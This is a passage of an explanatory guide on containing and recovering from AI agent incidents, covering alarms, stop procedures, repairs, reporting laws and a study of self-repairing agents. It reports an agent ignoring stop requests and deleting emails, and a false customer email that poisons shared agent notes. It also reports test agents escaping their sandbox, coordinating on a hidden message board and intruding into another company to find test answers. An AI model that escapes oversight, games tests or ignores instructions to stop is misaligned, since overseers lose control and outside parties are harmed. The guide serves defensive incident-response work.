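Forty alarms are a manageable daytime review queue, taking two hours at three minutes each. If staff time costs $30 an hour, the company spends $60 a day to catch about $150 of wrong refunds. Reviewing the 310 alarms from auto mode's first stage would cost $465 and catch the same amount.

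The same forty alarms would be intolerable as phone calls. About thirteen would come during an eight-hour night, and twelve of them would be false. Improving the catch rate would hardly help, because even perfect detection would add only 0.2 real alarms a day. To make half the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

Grouping related alarms prevents most false calls. Suppose software phones someone only if two flagged refunds come from the same agent in the same hour. With fifty agents and 24 hours, there are 1,200 combinations of agent and hour. The day's 36 false alarms form 630 possible pairs, and if they fall at random, each pair has a 1 in 1,200 chance of landing in the same combination. The result is about one false call every two days. If one faulty agent issues all four harmful refunds within an hour, the monitor will almost certainly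 flag at least two of them.

Four unrelated harmful refunds would hardly ever trigger a call, so single alarms should still go to the daytime queue. False alarms also cluster. A holiday sale can make hundreds of good refunds look unusual at once, so the company should expect more false calls than estimated here. Grouping alarms by policy clause, customer or receiving account catches faults that several agents share.

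Grouping alarms is even more useful during a fast fault. If all 500 refunds a minute are harmful, the monitor raises 475 alarms a minute, and the person on duty needs them combined into one message with a count.

Alarm rates can be very low in practice. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from staff deliberately testing the system. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced hundreds of thousands of alerts. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but nobody knows how many cases both the monitor and employees missed.

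### Severity levels and authority to stop

After an alarm, responders still need to judge how serious the incident is. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a method from OWASP, a software security organisation, that scores an incident from 1 to 4 in five categories: how well the AI works; data; availability; reputation and money; and the effort of repair. The highest score sets the incident's severity, so a leaked password can be critical even if no money has been lost.

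These are the refund company's invented levels. They include the thresholds of $10,000, $18,000 and $25,000 from its budget.

| Level and trigger | What software stops at once | Who is woken or told | Who may stop the agents | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: one flagged refund | That refund | Nobody woken; daytime queue | A reviewer may stop that case | The refund stays on hold |
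| 2: two related alarms, three refusals in a row, or $10,000 in an hour | The agent concerned, if there is one | Person on duty, by phone | Person on duty may stop any or all agents | The agent stays stopped; software phones the engineer after 10 minutes |
| 3: $18,000 in an hour, or related alarms from three agents | All but 10 refunds a minute | Person on duty and engineer, by phone | Either of them, alone | All refunds stop after 10 minutes |
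| 4: $25,000 in an hour, a refund outside the gateway, or a leaked credential | All refunds, and the agents' credentials | Engineer and incident commander, by phone | Either of them, alone | Everything stays stopped; software phones their deputies |

The last column matters most at night. At every level, if nobody responds, the agents' freedom stays the same or shrinks. Many people should be able to stop the agents but few should be able to restart them, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a needless restart.

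The role of "incident commander" comes from the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open industry project whose editors include staff of IBM, Cisco and Microsoft. For each task, the framework specifies who does the work, who is accountable for it, who gives advice and who is kept informed. The commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, and an engineer does the work in both cases.

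The framework also has legal staff advise on taking a model offline. If the refund company waited ten minutes for that advice during an uncapped fault, it would lose $200,000. The engineer should therefore stop the agents first, and the lawyers can then advise on how long to keep them off.

### When software should stop the agents without asking

Software should stop the agents without waiting for a person if the expected loss while the person decides exceeds the expected loss from a false stop. The exposure formula gives the expected loss while the person decides. Actions already under way (u) cause about the same loss whether or not the software waits, so they can be left out of the comparison.

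Suppose an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, a person needs thirty minutes to decide, and a false stop costs $2,700, as in the product recall example.

| Fault | Loss in 30 minutes | Expected loss from waiting | Expected cost of a false stop | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast, no cap | $600,000 | $60,000 | $2,430 | Software stops at once |
| Fast, $25,000 cap | $25,000 | $2,500 | $2,430 | About equal |
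| Slow, $3,000 an hour | $1,500 | $150 | $2,430 | A person decides |

The cap therefore makes asking a person affordable. If grouping raises the alarm's chance of being real to 50%, the middle row changes to $12,500 against $1,350, and software should stop the agents immediately.

Stopping one agent by mistake costs even less, about $54 if the cost is proportional to the number of agents. A single broken agent can pay out $12,000 in thirty minutes. This is why level 2 lets software stop an agent but not the fleet.

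### Why asking the agent to stop is not containment

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to ask for confirmation before acting on her email. It deleted hundreds of messages without asking and kept going despite her repeated attempts to stop it remotely, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she could stop the agent only by running to the computer and ending every process on it.

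The agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue said the larger inbox had triggered compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit. Compaction can drop an instruction along with other old text.

A message telling an agent to stop is just more text in its prompt. The model doesn't receive the message until the harness next queries it, possibly after several more tool calls, and even then it may not follow the instruction. Ending the processes worked for Yue because the agent ran on one computer that Yue could get to. Ending them would not cancel a refund that the payment service had already accepted.

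### The stop, step by step

At the refund company, a full stop has seven steps. Software can do the first two within seconds.

1. Refuse new actions at the gateway. The gateway checks a stop switch in the same indivisible step that reserves the money, and all copies of the gateway read the same switch.

2. Revoke the agents' credentials at the payment service, in case an agent has found a way around the gateway. Some access tokens work until they expire even after someone revokes the key behind them, so the company needs to know in advance how long that takes. Staff keep a separate read-only key for looking up refunds. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to cut off one outside connection within minutes without reinstalling the whole application. The refund agents could then lose access to payments and still answer questions.

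3. Cancel queued and scheduled work. The company holds refunds above $100 for an hour, so without this step payments would continue for an hour after the stop. Automatic retries and timers that restart agents have to stop too. Anthropic describes an agent of its own that queued deletions which would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, though auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Staff should move the queue aside instead of deleting it, because it contains evidence and genuine refunds.

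4. Stop child agents. Staff first block the creation of new agents, then use the parent numbers in the audit trail to find the ones still running. Ending a parent's process does not necessarily end its children, and a supervising agent may replace children that disappear, so the supervisor has to stop first. It is better to pause a process than to end it, because ending it erases what it held in memory.

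5. Deal with actions under way. Staff list every reservation without a known outcome, cancel those that the service still allows them to cancel, and look up the rest by request ID.

6. Preserve evidence. Staff copy the agents' prompts and memory, the queue, and the settings in force, and suspend any scheduled deletion of logs.

7. Confirm that activity has ceased. Staff check the payment service's own list of refunds as well as the gateway's log. They also try a small test refund with the agents' old key, which should fail. They keep watching for longer than the longest delay in the system, which here is the one-hour hold.

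The first two steps destroy no evidence, so they can safely come before forensic copying. CoSAI recommends making the copies before containment, but five minutes of copying during an uncapped fault would cost the refund company $100,000. The copying still has to come before anything that erases data, including the memory resets that CoSAI lists as a form of containment.

### When an abrupt stop does harm

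Stopping an agent abruptly can cause double payments, just as running out of tool calls halfway through a refund can. It can also leave a database change half finished, with two tables in conflict. An agent that controls a cooling system may be the only thing keeping a machine from overheating.

The operator should decide beforehand how to stop each kind of work. Refunds can stop at once. A database change can run as a single transaction, which the database reverses if it does not finish. A simple automatic controller or a person should take control of equipment before the agent loses access.

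The refund company's gateway could still let agents mark orders and write handover notes for two minutes after a stop, much like the tool calls reserved for finishing a case. Neither tool moves money, so leaving them on doesn't increase the amount paid out, whereas two more minutes of refunds could cost $40,000. If the fault involves false entries in the order records, the company has to shut off those tools too and leave the cleanup to staff.

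### Writing the playbook and practising it

CoSAI recommends that each playbook cover the type of incident, how to detect it, how to judge its severity, how to contain it, how to remove the cause and recover, and a communication plan with approved message templates. For "runaway refunds", the refund company already has the first four in its alarms, severity levels and stopping steps.

The framework also describes CACAO, a standard format for playbooks that software can run. A CACAO playbook can contain conditions, loops and parallel steps, and each step can be a computer command or an instruction to a person. All parallel steps must finish before the playbook continues. If one step revokes credentials while a parallel one waits for someone to answer the phone, an unanswered call would delay every later step, so the phone call belongs in a separate playbook.

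For agents, CoSAI adds records of tool calls with their arguments, retries and error rates. It also adds containment steps, which are to disable tools, tighten authorisation and check for excess permissions. One of its sample playbooks for prompt injection calls for suspending the user's session if the injected text came from a user, and taking the agent offline if the text was in the agent's own configuration. Isolating or disabling the affected part usually comes before alerting people, which suits faults that develop quickly.

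The samples have gaps that an operator must fill. All six deal with attacks or poisoned data, so none covers an agent that misreads a policy. They set no time limits and include no steps for an alert that nobody answers. CoSAI's containment advice for agents does not mention queued work or child agents.

CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, along with technical drills that test containment and measure response times. Dehghantanha proposes time-to-contain as a standard security measure for agents. The refund company can use the time measured in a drill as a realistic value for t. If a night-time drill takes fifty minutes instead of the assumed thirty, the possible loss without a cap rises from $600,000 to $1 million.

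## Repairing the damage, reporting it and restarting

Suppose that on Monday evening, agent 12 at the invented refund company reads a customer's email falsely claiming that the company has recalled its kettles and coffee machines and owes every buyer a refund. The agent saves the claim in a notes file that all fifty agents share. At two o'clock on Tuesday, the agents begin refunding buyers who never asked. After 54 seconds the total reaches $18,000, and the gateway slows refunds to ten a minute. Five minutes later, the engineer answers the phone and stops all the agents. By then the gateway has allowed 500 refunds worth $20,000, and staff have to work out which ones to take back.

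### Turning the record into a repair list

The audit trail lists what each agent read before each refund. In 20 cases, worth $800, the agent had read a request from the customer, and a person confirms that these refunds were right. In the other 480, the agent had read only the shared note and the order. If staff searched by time alone, they would reverse the 20 good refunds along with the rest. They could also miss refunds from Monday night, when agents may have acted on the note too slowly to set off an alarm. So staff also search for the note itself, and in this example they find no earlier cases.

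They then sort the effects into those the company can reverse, those it can compensate for, and those that are permanent. The company can reverse an effect if it can restore the earlier state on its own. It can compensate for an effect if a new action offsets it, which usually requires somebody else's cooperation.

| Effect | Number | Kind | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refunds still in the one-hour hold | 40, worth $6,000 | Reversible | Cancel them |
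| Orders wrongly marked as refunded | 480 | Reversible | Correct the mark once the money is settled |
| Wrong refunds paid | 430, worth $12,900 | Compensable | Ask the customers to repay |
| Wrong refunds with no known outcome | 10, worth $300 | Not yet known | Ask the payment service |
| Emails announcing a wrong refund | 480 | Permanent | Send a correction |
| Emails containing another customer's address | 3 | Permanent | Tell the people affected |

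The list should also include the genuine customers whose refunds the gateway refused or delayed during the incident. The audit trail includes refused calls, so staff can find these customers and pay them by hand.

### Repairing without paying or charging twice

A script that recovers 430 payments is also automation with access to customers' money, and Knight Capital's losses grew because of an attempted fix. The script should go through the gateway with a cap of its own, and staff should check its first ten recoveries before it continues. The work can then proceed in this order:

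1. Mark the 480 orders "do not pay or charge". Otherwise, a clerk who answers a complaint might repair an order that the script is also repairing.
2. Cancel the 40 refunds on hold, and confirm the cancellations with the payment service.
3. Look up the ten refunds with no known outcome. Suppose five went out and five did not. The company now has 435 wrong payments to recover, worth $13,050.
4. Ask those customers to repay. Before each charge or reminder, check whether the money has already come back, since some customers will return it unprompted.
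5. Correct each order's status only when its money is settled. If staff marked an order "not refunded" while the customer still had the money, the company might pay a later claim on the same order again.

Like each refund, each recovery needs its own request ID, such as "recover-refund-77120", to make retries safe. The company should get the customer's agreement before charging their card, because a surprise charge may lead to a dispute and more repairs.

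If customers return two-thirds of the money, the company recovers $8,700 and loses $4,350. Each attempt to recover a refund takes ten minutes of staff time, which costs $5 at $30 an hour, and brings back $20 on average. For a refund below $7.50, the attempt would cost more than it recovers, so the company would do better to let the customer keep the money.

Finally, staff compare the repaired list with records they did not write. Before any repayments, the payment service's list should show 455 refunds for the incident (435 wrong and 20 good), worth $13,850 in total. If it shows 456 refunds and $13,880, one $30 refund is missing from the trail.

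The bank's records are harder to use because a payment service often subtracts refunds and fees from the day's sales and deposits only what is left. Staff have to calculate the expected deposit. If they expected $1,850,000 but the bank received $1,849,970, they should look for the missing $30, which may be a refund that appears on neither list.

### Finding a cause that may not show itself twice

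A model may respond differently to the same input, so investigators may not be able to reproduce a failure by rerunning it, as engineers often can with ordinary software. CoSAI therefore advises investigators to preserve the model's raw output from the incident, along with the prompts and settings.

Staff can still replay the case many times against a fake payment service. Suppose the shared note causes a wrong refund in one replay out of twenty. Five replays would all look normal 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so staff could wrongly rule out the note. They need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. They should then remove the note, change nothing else, and repeat the test. If the wrong refunds appear only with the note, the note is at least part of the cause. The replays have to use the same model release, or a difference between releases could hide the fault.

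Deleting the note may not be enough. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, survey research on agents that save information and reuse it later. They argue that saved material can become unsafe when an agent gives it more authority than it had at first. In the email, the recall was one customer's claim, but in the shared notes it looked like company policy. They also distinguish stopping an event from repairing its cause. A repair has to cover every place from which the saved text could influence an agent again, because an attacker needs only one route that works. Few of the surveyed studies test whether a repair reaches the copies, or whether the problem returns once agents start saving information again.

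At the refund company, an agent may have copied the recall claim into a customer's file or a summary for the next shift. Staff can search the audit trail for every agent that read the note, then check what those agents wrote afterwards. Staff should then move the note and its copies somewhere the agents can't access and keep them as evidence.

Asking agent 12 why it saved the claim is quick but proves little. The model writes its answer from the transcript and the wording of the question, so "Did the email mislead you?" may prompt a yes. Staff can use the answer as a lead and test it with replays. They may also want another model to read the thousands of log entries. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI-based investigation tools too, and recommends running them in isolation. Here the log contains the false email, so a model that summarises the log will read the same text that misled the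 agents.

The email set off the incident, but a customer should not be able to move $20,000 with a false claim. Any agent could write to notes that all the others trusted, and the gateway did not require a customer's request before a refund. Fixing those two weaknesses protects the company from future false claims, however they are worded.

### AIR, a system for agents that repair their own incidents

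People need minutes or hours for this work. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, tested whether an agent could do much of it within seconds. Each rule in their system has a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident in plain language, and a remedy for the agent to carry out. In one example, the trigger is the tool for running Python code, and the check is whether a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected folder. The remedy is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files remain exposed.

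After each tool call, the software selects the rules whose trigger matches the tool. The agent decides whether each rule's check applies, using the current state of its environment, the latest result and some of the recent conversation. If it does, the agent carries out the remedy with its own tools and abandons the original task. It then writes a new rule, called a guardrail, that blocks similar plans. After the file incident, the guardrail blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into user folders.

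Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent. One wrote and ran code, one moved objects around a simulated home, and one used a web browser. They gave each agent risky tasks from existing safety tests, wrote the rules by hand from those tests' risk categories, and judged by hand whether the agent had caused and repaired an incident. The counts below are their results summed across categories.

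| | Code agent | Household agent | Browser agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Tasks that led to an incident | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Incidents detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Incidents repaired | 122 of 122 repairable | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Repeats prevented by a guardrail | 535 (94%) | 138 (97%) | 43 (91%) |
| Average time to check | 6.9 s | 8.6 s | 11.7 s |
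| Average time to repair | 10.5 s | 22.2 s | 25.9 s |
| Average time to write a guardrail | 49 s | 94 s | 36 s |
| Extra time on safe tasks | Not reported | 44% | 40% |

The code agent's perfect repair score covers only 22% of its incidents. The other 445 were in categories that Xiao and colleagues considered impossible to repair, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online. AIR is therefore not a reason to give an agent permission to delete things.

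Detection was weakest for biased code (22 of 30 cases detected) and for code with a missing default (19 of 30). Xiao and colleagues explain that the agent often failed to produce the intended fault, but the researchers had meant to exclude such tasks from the count. Some of the 567 incidents may therefore not have been incidents, in which case the true detection rate is higher.

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, 50 in the home and 35 in the browser. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5%, which would mean about 125 false alarms a day at the refund company. The extra time would matter less there. At ten seconds each, checking 3,600 refunds a day would take ten hours, or twelve minutes per agent.

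The tests also favoured AIR because the people who wrote its rules knew what kinds of incident to expect. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, the detection rate was 85% for the code agent, 96% for the household agent and 89% for the browser agent. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that could miss other dangerous objects. Others required impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file.

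Xiao and colleagues then removed the system's written remedies, so the agents had to work out their own repairs. The household agent's repair rate fell from 92% to 81% (the 92% differs slightly from the main results), and repairs took 29 seconds instead of 22. The browser agent's rate fell from 98% to 77%, but the figures may not be comparable, because the first matches 43 of the 44 detected incidents and the second matches 36 of all 47. Measured against all 47, the rate would have fallen from 91% to 77%.

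Xiao and colleagues tested the guardrails by running the same sample of tasks three times, keeping and refining the guardrails between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the code agent and from 67 to 5 to 2 for the household agent, on 100 tasks each, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser agent on 50 tasks. This is good evidence that guardrails prevent repeat incidents, but weaker evidence that they prevent new kinds. The results are also hard to judge without knowing how often the finished guardrails blocked harmless plans, which the paper does not report, because a guardrail that blocked everything would score just as well.

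### Should the agent that caused an incident also repair it?

The agent that caused an incident already has the context and the tools to repair it. It also waits for the check before taking its next action. If every check worked, fifty faulty agents could each issue only one wrong refund, totaling $2,000. Written rules make the agent's job easier because it only has to decide whether a described condition is true and then follow instructions.

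But the mistake that caused the incident can also make the check unreliable. An agent that treats the recall as real will conclude that its refunds were justified. The company could avoid this by checking instead whether the case contains a message from the customer, but the gateway can run that check before the refund, using ordinary code instead of a model.

Attackers make this problem worse because the recent conversation that AIR gives the agent for its check may contain the text that misled it. Xiao and colleagues did not report testing AIR against an attacker who writes text aimed at the check itself. They accept that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and suggest that the agent report its confidence and pass doubtful cases to a person. This would help only when the agent reports low confidence, so it would miss confident mistakes.

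Some remedies also destroy evidence. AIR's example rule for a phishing email has the agent delete the message. If the refund company had a similar rule, the agent might delete the shared note before anyone could trace where it came from.

For the refund company, it seems reasonable to let an agent put its own refund on hold, stop its case and call a person, because none of these steps moves money. A separate program with its own credentials should do the repairs. It should take its list of repairs from the gateway's records and the payment service. If a model has to judge difficult cases, it should see the order and the customer's request but not the first agent's notes.

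### Who must be told, and when

Most of the new laws on AI incidents apply to companies that develop models or AI systems, and the refund company does neither. It may still have to report the three emails that contained another customer's address, because data-breach laws apply whether a person or an agent sent the emails.

If the people affected are in the EU, the company normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to tell the data protection authority under Article 33 of the GDPR, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In the United States, all 50 states have their own breach laws, as CoSAI points out, and they differ in what counts as a breach and how soon a company must report it. Three postal addresses may fall below the threshold under many of these laws, but a lawyer would need to confirm this.

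| Law | Who has to report | Deadline | Applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Normally 72 hours | Now |
| US state breach laws | Companies holding residents' data | Varies | Now |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | From January 1, 2027 |
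| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 in certain urgent cases | On paper since August 2026 |

Frontier models are very large general-purpose models. New York's law defines them as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself make a company a developer. The harm must also be serious, so a run of wrong refunds would not qualify as a "critical safety incident". Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists examples of such incidents, including loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.

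New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, so it can file before it knows the cause. Members of the public can also file reports, so a company that only uses a model can report what it has seen.

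California's SB 53 sets a longer deadline of 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, which also reports that a similar law takes effect in Illinois at the start of 2027. A developer covered by both states' laws in California and New York should plan for New York's shorter deadline.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a likely link between its system and the incident and, according to the law firm Freshfields, no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two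 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

Probably no one has to file such a report yet. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the law's general starting date, and Article 73 is not among the exceptions. But the rules that define high-risk systems are postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, and Article 73 probably has little practical effect until they start.

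Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide* explains that under Article 26, deployers (companies that use a high-risk system) must tell the provider immediately if they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26 has also been postponed.

A company can become a provider without meaning to. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the example of a recruiting team that uses Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores and shortlists candidates. The team's company may count as the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's reporting duties once the rules apply.

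The EU law also affects the order of repairs. Freshfields points out that a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has told the authorities. Stopping an agent and copying its memory should be allowed, but clearing the memory first might not be. AIR writes a new guardrail within about a minute and a half of a repair, before anyone could have contacted an authority. A provider of a high-risk system would need legal advice before using AIR that way, and should at least keep an exact copy of the earlier state.

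### Conditions for restarting

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with agreed criteria, extra monitoring and leadership approval at the main steps. The refund company could require all of the following before any agent pays a refund again:

- Staff have explained every difference between the trail, the payment service's list and the bank deposit.
- The note and all its copies are out of the agents' reach.
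- The gateway refuses refunds without a customer's request, and has refused them in replays that included the original note.
- The agents have new credentials, and the old ones no longer work.
- Staff have reviewed the queue from the stop and removed refunds that they have since paid by hand.
- A named person who did not write the fix has approved the restart.

When staff never find the cause, they could restart the agent only if a control outside the model would have limited the same damage, and keep its budget smaller than before.

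The agents return in stages. At the company's normal rate, five agents handle 15 refunds an hour and twenty handle 60.

| Stage | Agents | Normal refunds an hour | Hourly hard cap | Move on after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | $600 | $1,000 | 300 refunds, about 20 hours |
| 2 | 20 | $2,400 | $5,000 | 1,000 refunds, about 17 hours |
| 3 | 50 | $6,000 | $25,000 | |

Even a fast fault that spanned two hourly allowances could cost at most $2,000 in the first stage and $10,000 in the second, instead of $50,000.

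The company moves on only if no agent has tried to issue a refund without a customer's request. Attempts count even though the gateway would now refuse them, because an attempt suggests that the note or a copy of it is still influencing the agents. With no attempts in 300 refunds, staff can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. With none in 1,000, they can be equally confident that it is below 0.3%.

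Requiring no wrong refunds of any kind would be too strict. If four in 3,600 refunds are harmful on an ordinary day, 1,000 refunds will include at least one harmful one about two-thirds of the time, so the company would keep failing the test even when nothing new was wrong.

A slow return takes a lot of staff time. During the first stage, people must handle the other 135 refunds an hour, which would occupy four or five employees at two minutes per refund. A company that cannot spare them may prefer a shorter first stage with an even lower cap. The company should also release delayed refunds gradually. After a full day's stop, $144,000 of claims may be waiting, and releasing them all at once would make the agents hit the cap and stop again.

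### A drill with a measurable pass

The company can practise all this without risking money by using test orders and a fake payment service. CoSAI recommends using drills to test both containment and recovery, and practising escalation and the notices to regulators. The limits below are invented and suit the refund company's budget.

| Part | Test | Pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap | With $200 left under the cap, fifty test agents request $200 each at the same moment | The gateway allows exactly one, and the total is $25,000 |
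| Stop | Staff stop the agents while refunds are queued, on hold and under way, and child agents are running | The payment service accepts no new refund after 60 seconds or at any time in the next 65 minutes, and it rejects the old key |
| Restore | Staff restore the order database from a backup and repair 480 wrong refunds mixed with 20 good ones | Staff find all 480 and reverse none of the good ones, nobody pays or charges twice, and the totals match to the cent within eight hours |
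| Telephone list | Software phones the people on duty at night without warning | Somebody with authority to stop the agents does so within ten minutes |
| Report | Staff draft a breach notice from the drill's records | A lawyer has a usable draft within 24 hours |

The 65 minutes in the stop test cover the one-hour hold on larger refunds. The restore test should include refunds with no known outcome and customers who have already repaid, because these cases are the most likely to cause a double charge.

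The cap test should allow no margin. At $20,000 a minute, an uncapped fault reaches the company's tolerable loss of $50,000 in two and a half minutes, so even a good result on the telephone test cannot make up for a faulty cap. The cap test also has to run with the same number of gateway copies as the live system, because one of the faults it should find is copies failing to share one total.

One answered phone call is weak evidence that staff on duty will answer reliably at night. If they answer only 70% of night calls, they have a 70% chance of passing a one-call test but only a 17% chance of answering five calls in a row. The company should spread several calls over different nights and staff. If any part of the drill fails, the agents should run on the first-stage cap of $1,000 an hour until staff have fixed the problem and repeated the test.

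## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of records and response

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to respond to a real incident, whereas the refund company's drill uses a fault its staff invented. OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test left their test environment through faults in supporting software and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test's answers. The agents ran without the system prompts and reviewing models that OpenAI uses in its products. Both companies have since published detailed accounts, so anyone can check one against the other, much as the refund company checks its trail against the payment service's list.

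### One timeline from two companies

The table combines OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary at length. Times are in UTC. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
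| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over a shared software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovers |
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent first obtains internal data from Hugging Face's systems |
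| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | The companies find that they are probably investigating the same incident |
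| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that all work using the main model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another checkpoint of the same family, found after the 23 July report |

The accounts disagree about what time on the morning of 9 July the agents took control of an outside system that belonged to neither company. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's report, has them running commands there from 04:01, while OpenAI's table gives 08:30. The earlier time is probably right, because Hugging Face recovered logs from that system and OpenAI's own table shows agents sharing access to it at 03:32. The accounts also differ by a day on OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face. Willison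 (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists it under 16 July, working from a video of OpenAI's conference talk, but OpenAI's written report gives 17 July.

According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches in its code repositories. OpenAI reports that an agent did modify a private repository and propose the change for review, though nobody merged it and the branch no longer exists. These accounts can both be true if the reviewers looked only at the repositories as they stood afterwards. This matters for designing an audit trail because only a log of events would reveal anything that an agent created and then deleted.

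Hugging Face also refers to "the agent", while OpenAI describes agents in many separate test runs. Roughly 700 of them coordinated, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). When many agents send commands through one outside system, they can easily look like a single attacker, and a defender who mistakes them for one may relax after blocking a single agent.

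Most of the times in the table come from the two companies' own logs. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, while the six-day investigation by METR and Redwood Research focused on how the agents behaved.

### Warnings from May onwards

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the intrusion. On 26 May, a team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access, but OpenAI describes no response. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the cybersecurity test and found that agents were using a shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. Agents had gained administrator access to that service the day before and kept it for more than a week.

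OpenAI responded much more strongly on 5 July, when it took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the fault they had used. But according to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not know about the message board, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI accepts that some of these early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

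The tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had internet access and a new message board. Deleting the old messages could not have been enough, because OpenAI had trained the main model while the first board existed. This resembles the false recall note at the refund company, except that here the lesson was probably retained in the model itself, which staff cannot search for copies.

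OpenAI's table also lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, less than twelve hours after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI may have found these only later. The refund company's restart rule counts blocked attempts, so under that rule they would have been a reason to keep the tests off.

### Hugging Face's first alerts did not reach a responder promptly

Hugging Face's software detected the intrusion, but the on-call staff did not hear about it in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system that uses a language model to sort security signals, and says that correlating those signals revealed the attack. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), another summary of the later report, adds that the system misjudged the severity of the result and did not alert the on-call staff, which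 delayed the response. noze instead blames a failure to combine the signals while the attack was running. ZenML's version fits Hugging Face's disclosure better, though both summaries agree that the alert's severity was too low.

Neither summary gives the length of the delay. About 58 hours passed between the first confirmed loss of internal data and the last recovered action, so the delay was some part of that. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. This began on a Saturday afternoon, so an alert left until Monday morning would have been read more than a day after the agents gained that access.

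Hugging Face has since changed its alerting to page a responder within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week. But SANS, a security training organisation, says the early reconnaissance consisted of low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. A paging rule would still miss such probes unless it grouped related alerts, as the refund company's does.

Lee, who wrote the SANS account and co-wrote the post-mortem it describes, also recommends planting fake credentials and systems. No legitimate program has a reason to touch them, so a single use is strong evidence of an intruder. The refund company could easily add a payment key that no agent needs and page the engineer if anyone tries it.

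### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

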